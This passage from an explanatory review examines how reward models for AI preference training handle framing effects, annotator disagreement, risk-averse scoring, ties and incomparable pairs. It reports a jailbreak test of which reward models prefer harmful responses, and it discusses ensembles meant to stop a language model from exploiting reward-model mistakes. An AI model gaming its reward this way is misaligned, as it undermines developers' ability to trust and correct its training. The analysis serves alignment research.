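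The r² of the mean-and-variance model was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture, compared with 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the categorical model. Both models had their lowest r² on the mixture, so the measure can reveal mixed criteria that nobody has flagged. But a company would have trouble interpreting a single figure, because an r² of 0.53 came from mixed criteria in the mean-and-variance model and from harmlessness labels alone in the categorical model.

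The researchers then tested whether the extra information could protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. They collected 187 pairs of responses, each with one safe and one harmful response to the same jailbreak, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also tried risk-averse selection, which ranks responses by a low point in their range of possible scores instead of the mean. They used the 1st percentile, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution.

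| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
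| Categorical, by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Harmful responses often got high marks for helpfulness and low marks for harmlessness, so their scores had a wide range and a poor 1st percentile. Risk aversion reduced the categorical model's failures from 60 pairs to 25, compared with 47 for the standard model. The mean-and-variance model with risk aversion failed on only 9 fewer pairs than the standard model, and it lost about two points of accuracy. Without risk aversion, both distributional models did worse than the standard one. The researchers tested only the reward models' rankings and did not train a chatbot on them.

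Helpfulness and harmlessness are different criteria rather than two frames for one question. The experiment suggests that a distributional model can detect when someone has mixed labels from different questions, but not that it can distinguish such a mixture from a mixture of labels from different people.

### Do the models notice when annotators disagree?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement among real annotators of AI responses, using MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, including the contentious ones that its makers had dropped. It counted preferences as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

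To find out why, they examined samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of limited ability | 4% | 4% |
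| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which kind of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. Their table supports the narrower conclusion that most of these pairs differ in ways people could reasonably disagree about. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and responses. They did not ask the annotators, vary the question, or have anyone judge a pair again, so they could not separate lasting tastes from passing ones. Three of the researchers independently labeled the same 50 examples from each dataset, and their agreement on the causes was moderate (0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect).

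Next they trained reward models on both datasets. Ordinary models scored the preferred response nearly as far above the other when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label and not just the majority's.

Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model uses more of the information in the labels. It treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. It also allows the scores of two responses to be correlated, assuming that annotators who often call a pair tied see the responses as similar. Training fits the predicted share of annotators giving each answer to the actual share. Zhang and colleagues' classification model instead predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5.

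They measured how well each model predicted individual preferences and how well it detected divided pairs. The detection score is the chance that a model ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random high-agreement pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
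| Mean-and-variance, 2023 training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classification | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The newer distributional models detected disagreement better than chance without losing much accuracy, but even the best model, scoring 0.648, still made many mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues' 2023 method predicted preferences poorly. That may be due to how Zhang and colleagues trained it, because a similar model performed about as well as Bradley-Terry in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

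A framing effect could improve the detection score. If the platform had shown half the annotators one question and half another, this test would have counted their disagreement as real and credited a model that predicted it.

### The same 55% from different people

In the example of 100 annotators, B gets 55% of the labels when the "keep" and "discard" questions are mixed evenly. B would get the same share if 55 people always favoured B and 45 always favoured A. The table adds two possibilities and assumes that people don't remember their earlier answers.

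| What the company collects | 55 always favour B, 45 always A | 20 follow the frame | 30 follow it, 10 move against it | Everyone has a 55% chance of picking B each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's share, one label each, question not recorded | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B's share under "keep" and "discard", one label each | 55%, 55% | 65%, 45% | 65%, 45% | 55%, 55% |
| People who change when asked the same question twice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49.5% |
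| People who change when asked both questions | 0% | 20% | 40% | 49.5% |

The top row is the same for all four groups, so no reward model can use those data to tell them apart, however it represents uncertainty. If the company randomly assigns the questions and records which one each person was asked, it can measure the average shift. To find out who shifts, it has to ask the same people both questions.

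Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what such data can identify in general, and check their results on simulated labels. They code the two answers as +1 and −1 and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people's average answers. It can be calculated as

τ = 2 × (rate at which two people disagree − rate at which one person's two answers disagree)

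If 55 people always favour B and 45 always favour A, two random people disagree 49.5% of the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so τ is 0.99. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 follow the frame, and the company chooses the question at random each time. Two random people still disagree 49.5% of the time, but the frame-followers contradict themselves half the time, which averages 10% across all 100 annotators, so τ = 2 × (0.495 − 0.10) = 0.79. The 0.20 drop is the variation caused by the frame.

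But if the company permanently assigns each person to one question, nobody contradicts themselves and τ returns to 0.99, because the frame-followers now look like people with lasting opinions. Saravanan and colleagues warn that τ includes any stable influence, including a different reading of the task. A platform that always shows each worker the same version of its interface will therefore record framing effects as real disagreement, even if it collects repeated answers.

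Some people have no preference but must choose anyway. An even split in answers could therefore come from two groups with stable, opposing preferences, from people who each answer inconsistently, or from people with no preference. Asking each person the same question several times separates the stable groups from the other two cases, but only an option such as "no preference" identifies the people who don't have one.

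Collecting enough data for each pair would be expensive. In their simulation, the three cases are at least 0.13 away from the cut-offs between them. With that margin, their formulas show that about 36,000 ordinary labels, 9,000 pairs of repeated answers and 570 answers with the option to abstain are enough for 95% reliability on one pair. Fewer can work, as the simulation succeeded with 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each other kind. But even that is far more than the three to five labels a pair usually gets, so companies would have to estimate these quantities for groups of similar pairs.

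In a related result, Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of estimators, which includes most practical methods, can't use anonymous labels to estimate how much preferences vary between people, but that linking two labels from the same person is enough. A company can link labels by storing an anonymous number for each annotator, which costs little. It is less clear how many links the company needs. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies this question for people who use AI models for different tasks.

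If the data records which question was asked, engineers can give the reward model a separate term for the question. In the example, B's lead is 0.62 under "keep" and −0.20 under "discard", so the model can split the lead into a shared part of 0.21 and a frame part of +0.41 for "keep" and −0.41 for "discard". This separates the framing effect from the rest, but 0.21 is not the true preference, because it depends on weighting the two questions equally.

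Several recent models relax the assumption that everyone has the same preferences, but they can't replace records of how each question was framed. *MiCRo* (2025) fits several Bradley-Terry models, one for each hidden subpopulation. If it found two groups in labels with unrecorded frames, engineers wouldn't know whether the groups reflected different people or differently framed questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead allows some annotators to be more consistent than others, depending on their context. This could represent a frame that makes people careless, but not one that changes which response they prefer, because a less consistent annotator still favours the same response more often than not. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looks for a set of reward functions that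 split over each pair in the same proportions as the annotators, whether the split came from framing or real disagreement.

### How wide is wide?

Mean-and-variance models have another identification problem, which Fang and colleagues describe. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The model could predict 55% for B with a lead of 0.18 and both standard deviations at 1, or with a lead of 0.36 and both at 2. So the labels alone don't determine the size of the spread.

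Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each response, which say whether its quality exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances of a yes, and z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve with those shares below them, then

σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + σz₁

With thresholds of −1 and 1, if 84% of judgments put a response above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is about −1, so the response's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Zhang and colleagues' model also sets the scale with fixed cut-offs, at 0.5 and 1.5.

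In the experiments, though, the extra labels came from other reward models or language model judges. The method relies on these labels varying the same way annotators' opinions do. A single machine score for each response carries no information about disagreement between people, so the resulting spread may partly measure how hard the score is to predict.

The results also differ between benchmarks. With MultiPref as training data and one of the language models as judge, accuracy rose from 71.7% for Bradley-Terry to 80.4% on RewardBench, but fell from 59.3% to 58.2% on PPE-P. Even if the added labels measured the spread perfectly, they would not show how much of it comes from framing.

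### Why a group of models can be confident and wrong

Spread in the labels is different from uncertainty about the reward model's parameters, which shrinks as data accumulate. If 55% of people would choose B, more data will make the estimate of that share more precise but won't make people agree. *RewardUQ* (2026) distinguishes mean-and-variance models, which capture the spread in the labels, from ensembles, the most common way to estimate uncertainty about the model.

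To build an ensemble, engineers train several reward models with different random starting points, data samples or underlying language models. They then score each response with all of them. If the scores differ a lot, the response is probably unlike anything in the training data. To be cautious, engineers can use the lowest score, or a lower bound such as the average minus some multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose three models give one response scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and another 1, 4 and 6. Using the lowest score favors the first response (2.9 against 1), even though the second has a higher average (3.7 against 3.0).

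Reward model ensembles are meant to stop a language model from exploiting one reward model's mistakes. An early test was *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which reviews such work, reports that ensembles hold up better when their members are pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text) than when they share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning. But even separately pretrained members share some failures, which the language model can still exploit. The review also reports that in 2022 Gleave and Irving found only a weak relation between an ensemble's estimated uncertainty and its actual errors, which they attributed partly to the members' shared underlying model.

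A shared frame causes a similar failure, and separate pretraining wouldn't prevent it. Suppose the company has 10,000 labels from the "keep" question for pairs like A and B, and trains each ensemble member on 10,000 labels drawn at random from that set with replacement. The members all give B a lead of about 0.62, with a standard deviation of only about 0.02 between them. Subtracting two standard deviations still leaves a lead of 0.58. The "discard" question would have given −0.20, which is lower by 0.82, or about 40 times the ensemble's standard deviation. If the company needs the model to block unacceptable responses, and "discard" is the better question for that purpose, then every member scores the wrong response higher while the ensemble's measured uncertainty is low.

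Training half the members on each question would reveal the problem, because their leads would split into two groups, one near 0.62 and the other near −0.20. But a company that can do this has already collected and recorded both frames, so it could compare the two percentages directly.

The newest results on cautious scoring don't test for this. Fang and colleagues had their reward models select the best of several responses to each of 500 prompts. A larger reward model judged the responses to be better when they were selected by a lower percentile, but no people rated them. If the judge and the tested models had learned from labels with the same frame, sharing that frame would have improved the tested models' results.

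### Whom does caution favour?

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the principle behind such methods as pessimism, which means lowering a response's effective reward when the reward model is uncertain. This makes sense if the uncertainty comes from a lack of data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also reduces rewards where annotations vary. A response can then get a lower reward because people disagree about it, and collecting more data won't remove that penalty.

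In the running example, this would probably hurt B. Its strength and flaw make its score vary widely between questions, while A's stays about the same. Suppose the standard deviations are 1.5 for B and 0.5 for A. For B to win 55% of the labels, its mean has to be 0.20 higher than A's. But at the 10th percentile, B scores 1.72 below A's mean and A only 0.64 below it, so the company selects A. B wins only if the company uses a percentile above the 42nd. The result now depends on the choice of percentile instead of the choice of question, and a low percentile favors bland responses over ones with obvious strengths and flaws.

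Shirali and colleagues give an example of how ordinary preference learning can also favour what few people really want. Three equally large groups judge summaries:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but the highest Borda count, because two of the three groups prefer it to either alternative. Cautious scoring wouldn't correct this, because the medium summary also has the best worst case and would win again.

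Risk aversion gives priority to the people whom a response would serve worst, even if they lose very little and others gain a lot. This can either protect or hurt a minority. Suppose a joke is worth 1 to 95% of users and −9 to the 5% it insults. Its average value is positive, but its 1st percentile is −9, so a risk-averse company rejects it. Now suppose information about Pell Grants is worth 9 to the 20% of students who need it and −1 to everyone else, while leaving it out is worth 0 to all. Including it is better by 1 point on average, but a risk-averse company leaves it out because the 1st percentile is −1 with it and 0 without it.

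A normal curve makes this worse because it is symmetric, so unusually high scores imply unusually low ones. The grant information has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4, so its 1st percentile on a normal curve is −8.3, although nobody values it below −1. A mean-and-variance model that had learned these numbers would rank it below a useless response worth −5 to everyone. A categorical model could avoid this mistake if it had learned the true values, but choices alone may not reveal them.

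The effect of cautious scoring on refusals depends on which response people disagree about. In the jailbreak test, cautious scoring favoured safe responses because the harmful ones had mixed labels. But Zhang and colleagues found that annotators also disagree about refusals, including which of two refusals is better. If a chatbot refuses a question about medication, a worried parent may find the refusal useless while others find it responsible. Cautious scoring would then penalise the refusal because people disagree about it.

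Some common evaluations favor compliance instead. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, Zhang and colleagues' language-model judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A company could therefore train a chatbot to refuse contested requests out of caution, then have an automated judge score it lower for refusing.

Instead of turning the spread into a penalty, a company can use it to find divided pairs, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, and then remove them or handle them separately. Saravanan and colleagues outline a rule that depends on the cause of the variation. It calls for getting more information if many people have no preference, adapting to the user if there is lasting disagreement, and treating the variation as noise otherwise. Framing effects can fall into either of the last two categories. If each annotator always sees the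 same question, the rule treats the effect as lasting disagreement and adapts the model to the user, even though differences between users didn't cause it. If the questions vary at random, the rule treats the effect as noise and averages it out, weighting each question by how often the company happened to ask it.

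## What changes if the training target leaves some pairs of responses unranked?

Filtering, averaging and cautious scoring all rank one response above the other. When the majority favours B under one question and A under another, a company could instead record no ranking between them. The training target is then a partial order, a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Leaving the pair unranked keeps the framing effect on it out of the training data. But the model must still give the user an answer, so something other than the annotators' labels has to decide which one.

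### Why an annotator may not choose

An annotator may have no preference between two responses for several reasons. She may find them equally good, which economists call indifference. She may find each better in its own way and be unable to weigh one advantage against the other, so that she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. This is incomparability. She may also know too little to judge, or have no view on the matter.

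The small-improvement test from philosophy can rule out the first reason. In the earlier example of a user who may leave a job to care for a parent, response A sets out the financial and legal points, and response B is warm and recommends leaving. Suppose an annotator prefers neither. Researchers then add one useful fact to A, such as the deadline for requesting unpaid leave, and call the result A+. She agrees that A+ is better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. So if she still prefers neither A+ nor B, A and B were not equally good.

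This doesn't prove that A and B are incomparable, because she may miss small differences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a person who has a single scale of value but notices only differences above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 point, and A, B and A+ are worth 0, 0.8 and 1.5. She can tell A+ from A but not B from either, so her answers are the same as they would be if B were incomparable to both.

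A second improvement can separate the two explanations. If A++ is noticeably better than A+, and A+ is noticeably better than A, then A++ is more than 2 points above A. B is at most 1 point above A, so A++ is more than 1 point above B, and she should notice that it is better. If she still can't choose, a single scale with a fixed threshold does not explain her answers. The threshold may not be fixed, though, since an added fact is easier to see than the difference between a legal summary and a kind letter. Benavoli and colleagues use the term "proper" incomparability only for people who judge on more than one scale, such as information and warmth.

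An annotator may also give the same answers out of ignorance. If she can't tell whether A's legal points are correct, she may decline to rank either version of A against B, but a lawyer could tell her whether they are.

| Why she doesn't choose | After a small improvement to A | After more information | Sensible treatment in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Prefers A+ to B | Still equal | Give both the same score |
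| Incomparable | Often still can't choose | Often still can't choose | Leave the pair unranked |
| Doesn't know enough | Often still can't choose | May choose | Find the information, or ask someone who has it |
| Has no view | Could answer anything | Could answer anything | Leave the label out |

### A ranking that holds in every frame

A company can also infer from ordinary choices which pairs to leave unranked. In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule for assessing people's welfare when their choices depend on the frame. In the notation of Salant and Rubinstein, who define a similar ranking, it is:

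B ranks above A if c(S, f) ≠ A for every admissible frame f and every set S that contains both

B ranks above A only if the person never picks A when B is available, whatever the frame. In the example of 100 annotators, the rule ranks B above A for the 45 who always favour B, and A above B for the 35 who always favour A. It leaves the pair unranked for the 20 whose choice depends on the frame.

To get one target for the whole group, the company could apply the rule to majorities. B gets 65% of the votes under the "keep" question and 45% under "discard", so the majority flips and the pair stays unranked. If B got 58% and 52%, it would rank above A even though the wording still moved 6% of the votes. The rule therefore removes only framing effects that change the winner. Effects on the size of the majority remain, and they will affect training if the company also uses that size.

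Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If this happens under every question, the rule produces a cycle instead of a partial order. Engineers can avoid cycles by training one reward model for each question and comparing scores, because the order of numerical scores can't be circular.

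Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, argue that a reversal shows people have no preference, because they count an attraction as a preference only if it survives irrelevant changes in the context. One of their examples resembles the highway problem. When people chose directly between two programmes for a polluted beach, 48% picked the more expensive full clean-up. When others filled in a figure to make the programmes equally attractive, only 12% of the answers favoured the full clean-up.

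Much of this argument depends on how "preference" is defined. Goldin and Reck define a preference by the person's objectives, so for them a reversal may mean that one frame misled someone who did have a preference. If they are right, an unranked pair shows only that the company couldn't find the preference. Cailloux and Destercke acknowledge that some researchers keep preferences complete by studying a single format, such as choices but not judgments. A company that uses only the "keep" question does the same.

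### How little might the rule rank?

With enough frames, the rule may rank almost no pairs. Salant and Rubinstein's shopper will buy any product that has enough advertisements, so no product ranks above another across all levels of advertising. Less extreme framing effects can also leave many pairs unranked. If each frame independently reversed a random tenth of the pairs, two frames would agree on 82% of pairs, but ten would all agree on only 35%.

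Small samples also make the rule leave more pairs unranked. If 52% of people favour B under both questions, and the company collects 100 labels for each, the two majorities will differ about 40% of the time by chance. With 10,000 labels for each question, they would almost never differ. A company should therefore check whether more labels would settle a pair before it treats the pair as incomparable.

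Someone must also decide which frames are admissible. If the company excludes the "discard" question, B ranks above A, and excluding the "keep" question instead reverses that order. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst exclude choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, but not merely because the analyst dislikes the result. But annotators may understand both questions and still answer them differently.

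One advantage of the rule over averaging is that adding a frame can remove a ranking but cannot reverse it, while adding a frame to an average can change which response wins. A company that wants B to win has to leave out the "discard" frame, and outsiders can notice the omission if the company publishes its list of frames.

### What happens when annotators may decline to choose?

A form could offer three answers besides A and B: "equally good", "cannot compare" and "no view". Many forms offer at most a single tie button, which an annotator might press to mean any of the three. HelpSteer2's form had no tie button.

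Companies have some reason to be wary of such options. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically shifted the distribution of answers. In survey experiments by Krosnick and colleagues (2002), people chose "no opinion" more often late in the questionnaire and when they put little effort into answering. If the option mainly removed answers from people without opinions, leaving it out should have made answers less consistent over time, but it did not. The people in these studies were answering survey questions rather than judging AI responses.

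The effect on the frame gap depends on who uses the new option. If the 20 frame-followers all answer "cannot compare", B gets 45 votes and A gets 35 under either question, and the gap disappears. But suppose the frame-followers keep choosing, and 16 of the others use the option to save effort, 9 of whom would have chosen B and 7 A. Of the 84 people who still choose, 67% pick B under "keep" and 43% under "discard". The gap grows from 20 points to 24 because the wording didn't affect any of the people who left.

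The format may also influence how often people decline to rank a pair. When Bansal and colleagues compared ratings and rankings, 45% of pairs were tied in one format but not in the other. So a company can't assume that pairs tied in one format would also be tied in another.

A company can make "cannot compare" less attractive as a shortcut. It could ask anyone who gives that answer to name one advantage of each response, which takes about as much work as justifying a choice. It could also include pairs in which one response is a damaged copy of the other, because an annotator who answers "cannot compare" on those is probably not trying.

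Cailloux and Destercke mention another approach, by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, who count two options as incomparable if a person will pay a small price to postpone the decision. Similarly, an annotator could give up part of a bonus to pass a pair to someone else. This would deter people who only want to save time. It might also push some who can't compare the responses into choosing one, and the wording could then influence their choice again.

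### What a forced choice hides

Benavoli and colleagues argue that alignment data build in completeness, the assumption that a person can always say which option is better or that they are equal. They give a model of what happens when someone with two scales has to choose anyway. She combines the scales with a weight w, and w varies from one decision to the next:

combined value = w × (value on scale 1) + (1 − w) × (value on scale 2)

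Suppose w averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. If B leads A by 0.2 on both scales, its combined lead is 0.2 at every weight, so she always chooses B. Suppose instead that B leads by 2 points on the first scale and trails by 2 on the second. Its average combined lead is still 0.2 (0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 2), but she chooses A whenever w falls below 0.5, so she picks B only about 69% of the time.

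A reward model with one scale would treat her changes of mind as errors, even though she applied her two scales faithfully. The two-scale model can also explain framing effects if the question changes w. The "keep" question might put more weight on B's strength, and the "discard" question more on its flaw. If one response is better on both scales, no change in weight can reverse the ranking, so the rankings that hold for every weight are the ones on which both scales agree.

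Benavoli and colleagues, who call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start", then consider an AI assistant that can either act or defer to its user. In their model, an assistant that is certain what the user values will never defer to her if she appears to make errors. If she is allowed to answer that two options are incomparable, her choices no longer look like errors, and the assistant no longer has this reason not to defer.

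That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, which consists of proofs and simulations without annotators or language models. Some annotation forms also avoid forcing a choice by offering a tie or "neither" option. But training a reward model to treat every undecided answer as a tie still assumes completeness.

### Dropping a pair does not leave it unranked

The simplest way to train on a partial order is to drop the unranked pairs. Developers often do this with close pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that in training Llama 3, Meta kept pairs in which annotators had marked one response as better or significantly better, and discarded pairs of similar responses.

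The reward model will still rank pairs left unranked in training. If other comparisons put response B two points above response C, and response A one point above C, the model puts B one point above A, even if nobody compared A with B. When it has little data on A or B, it generalises from similar responses.

Chen and colleagues measured this in a translation task. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst became a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores became a tied pair. The researchers then trained language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats a response's score as higher the more training has raised its probability. On new pairs, the results for one setting were:

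| Training data and method | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Standard deviation of the lead on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only, standard DPO | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Clear and tied pairs, standard DPO | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Clear and tied pairs, DPO with a tie model | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

A 13-point lead means a near-certain preference in the Bradley-Terry model, so the model trained only on clear pairs often predicted a near-certain preference in pairs that the researchers had built to be equal. The tie model fixed most of this, but it also classified more of the clear pairs as ties.

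Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to standard DPO made translations and summaries worse. With a tie model, the outputs were about as good as with clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the starting model. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes the same problem in a reward model for videos, where standard Bradley-Terry training often gave tied pairs sizeable differences in scores. Chen and colleagues used automatic scores for both the ties and the translation quality, so their results show how training handles ties but not whether annotators would declare them.

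### Models with ties

The tie model in the last row of the table comes from Rao and Kupper, who proposed it in 1967. It adds a threshold α to the Bradley-Terry formula. If d is A's lead over B, then

P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(B wins) = σ(−d − α), and P(tie) is the remainder

Chen and colleagues set α to about 1.10, so that two responses with equal scores tie half the time. A response with a two-point lead then wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%.

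Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that annotators choose at random when they see a tie but have to pick a response. Each response then gets half of the 25% of comparisons that are ties, so the stronger one wins about 83% of the time, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives a lead of 1.61 instead of 2. Liu and colleagues derive a correction for this.

Their correction doesn't help if people who see a tie follow the frame instead of choosing at random. Suppose the 20 frame-followers would all declare a tie if the form allowed it. If they instead chose at random, the vote would be 55 for B and 45 for A. But under the "keep" question all 20 choose B, so the vote is 65 to 35, and a correction for random choices doesn't remove that shift. Liu and colleagues also found that training with ties worked better than training without them, but language models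 had labeled the ties in their data because few human datasets include any.

A tie model also fails when two responses are incomparable. It treats an unranked pair as nearly equal, so training pulls the scores of A and B together. Since A+ scores higher than A, it then scores higher than B too, although the annotator in the small-improvement test preferred neither A+ nor B. No model with a single score per response can avoid this entirely, because two scores are always either ranked or equal, and an incomparable pair is neither.

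### Partial-order models and sets of reward functions

Some older methods produce partial orders by letting a model abstain. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (2011) describes a ranker that treats two options as incomparable when the predicted probability of either order is too low. Abstaining this way can make the result intransitive. Suppose the threshold is 70%, and the predicted probabilities are 72% for A over B, 72% for B over C, and 65% for A over C. The ranker then places A above B and B above C but leaves A and C unranked. Deriving all the probabilities from one model can prevent this. With Bradley-Terry scores, for example, the first two probabilities imply 87% for A over C, which is above the threshold.

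*A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (2018) also predicts partial orders, using crowdsourced comparisons. But a ranker that abstains when it is uncertain does not distinguish incomparable pairs from pairs it has too little data to rank.

Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, instead treat incomparability as part of the preference. Their model gives each option several hidden scores and ranks one option above another only if it is higher on all of them. Suppose the scores stand for information and warmth:

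| Response | Information | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| A+ | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 3.0 |

A+ scores higher than A on both, so it ranks above A, while B stays unranked against each of them. A single score can't represent this pattern. With only one hidden score per option, the model reduces to a standard ranking model that gives the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs.

The model also predicts what people do when they must give a complete ranking. In its simplest version, they pick at random among the rankings that respect the partial order, which here are B, A+, A; A+, B, A; and A+, A, B. B is above A in two of the three, so the model predicts that 67% of people will rank B above A, compared with 50% if they see only A and B. Adding a better version of A therefore increases the share of people who rank B above A, although nobody prefers either, and a company that trained on these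 rankings would teach its AI a preference that doesn't exist.

Li and colleagues report that their models outperformed existing ones on pairwise judgments of sounds and on sequences of actions by language-model agents. They compared the models using a statistical criterion that estimates predictive accuracy from the same data the models were fitted to. They have not tested the models on preference labels for AI responses, where two limits would matter. Counting the rankings that respect a partial order is feasible only up to about 40 options, although a related model avoids the count. Also, an option's features raise or lower all of its hidden scores by the same amount, so the model can predict the overall quality of a response it has never seen, but not whether the response is strong on one score and weak on another.

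A reward model must score new responses, so a set of ordinary reward functions may be more practical. Cailloux and Destercke describe robust methods that keep every model consistent with what a person has said and rank two options only when all the models agree. A company could train one reward function on the "keep" labels and another on the "discard" labels. The first would score B 0.62 above A and the second would score it 0.20 below, so the pair would stay unranked. An ensemble trained only on "keep" labels would rank B above A.

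No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on a set of frame-specific reward functions like this. The closest evidence is about the choices language models make themselves. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven openly available models choose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. One task used the Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

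Chawla and colleagues tested whether random error around a single ranking could explain such cycles, and rejected that explanation for nearly all combinations of model and task. The cycles remained when the prompt wording and option order were fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than one ranking did. On the Moral Machine, the effective number of rankings was 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B, 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, and 2.6 in the human data.

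These mixtures don't always reflect different values. It took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities has more people, a question with one correct answer. If a company ranked responses only when all of a model's hidden rankings agreed, it might leave a pair unranked because the model didn't know the answer.

### What does the model do with an unranked pair?

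The user still needs an answer. Preference training usually starts from a reference model, an earlier version of the language model that has learned from example answers, and penalises departures from it. Liu and colleagues give the ideal result of this training:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model answers prompt x with response y, π_ref is the same probability for the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For two responses this gives

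π(B) / π(A) = π_ref(B) / π_ref(A) × exp((r(B) − r(A)) / β)

If A and B have equal rewards, the last factor is 1 and the reference model's odds don't change. Suppose that when the reference model gives one of these two responses, it gives A 75% of the time, and that β is 0.1:

| Training target | B's lead in reward | B's odds multiplied by | B's share of the two after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep" labels | 0.62 | 488 | 99% |
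| "Discard" labels | −0.20 | 0.13 | 4% |
| Even mix | 0.20 | 7.4 | 71% |
| Unranked, with equal rewards | 0 | 1 | 25% |

Leaving the pair unranked stops training from turning a small majority into a near-certainty, but users will now get A three times as often as B. If the people who wrote the example answers were told to be informative, those instructions may be why A's share is 75%. The framing effect would then have moved to an earlier stage, where nobody was asking about preferences. A company could test this by repeating the training from a reference model trained on different example answers and seeing whether the shares change.

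Engineers who want equal rewards also have to train the two scores toward each other, because Chen and colleagues' results show that dropping the pair is not enough. The earlier problem with A+ then returns, since if it scored higher than A, it would also score higher than B.

### Other ways to choose

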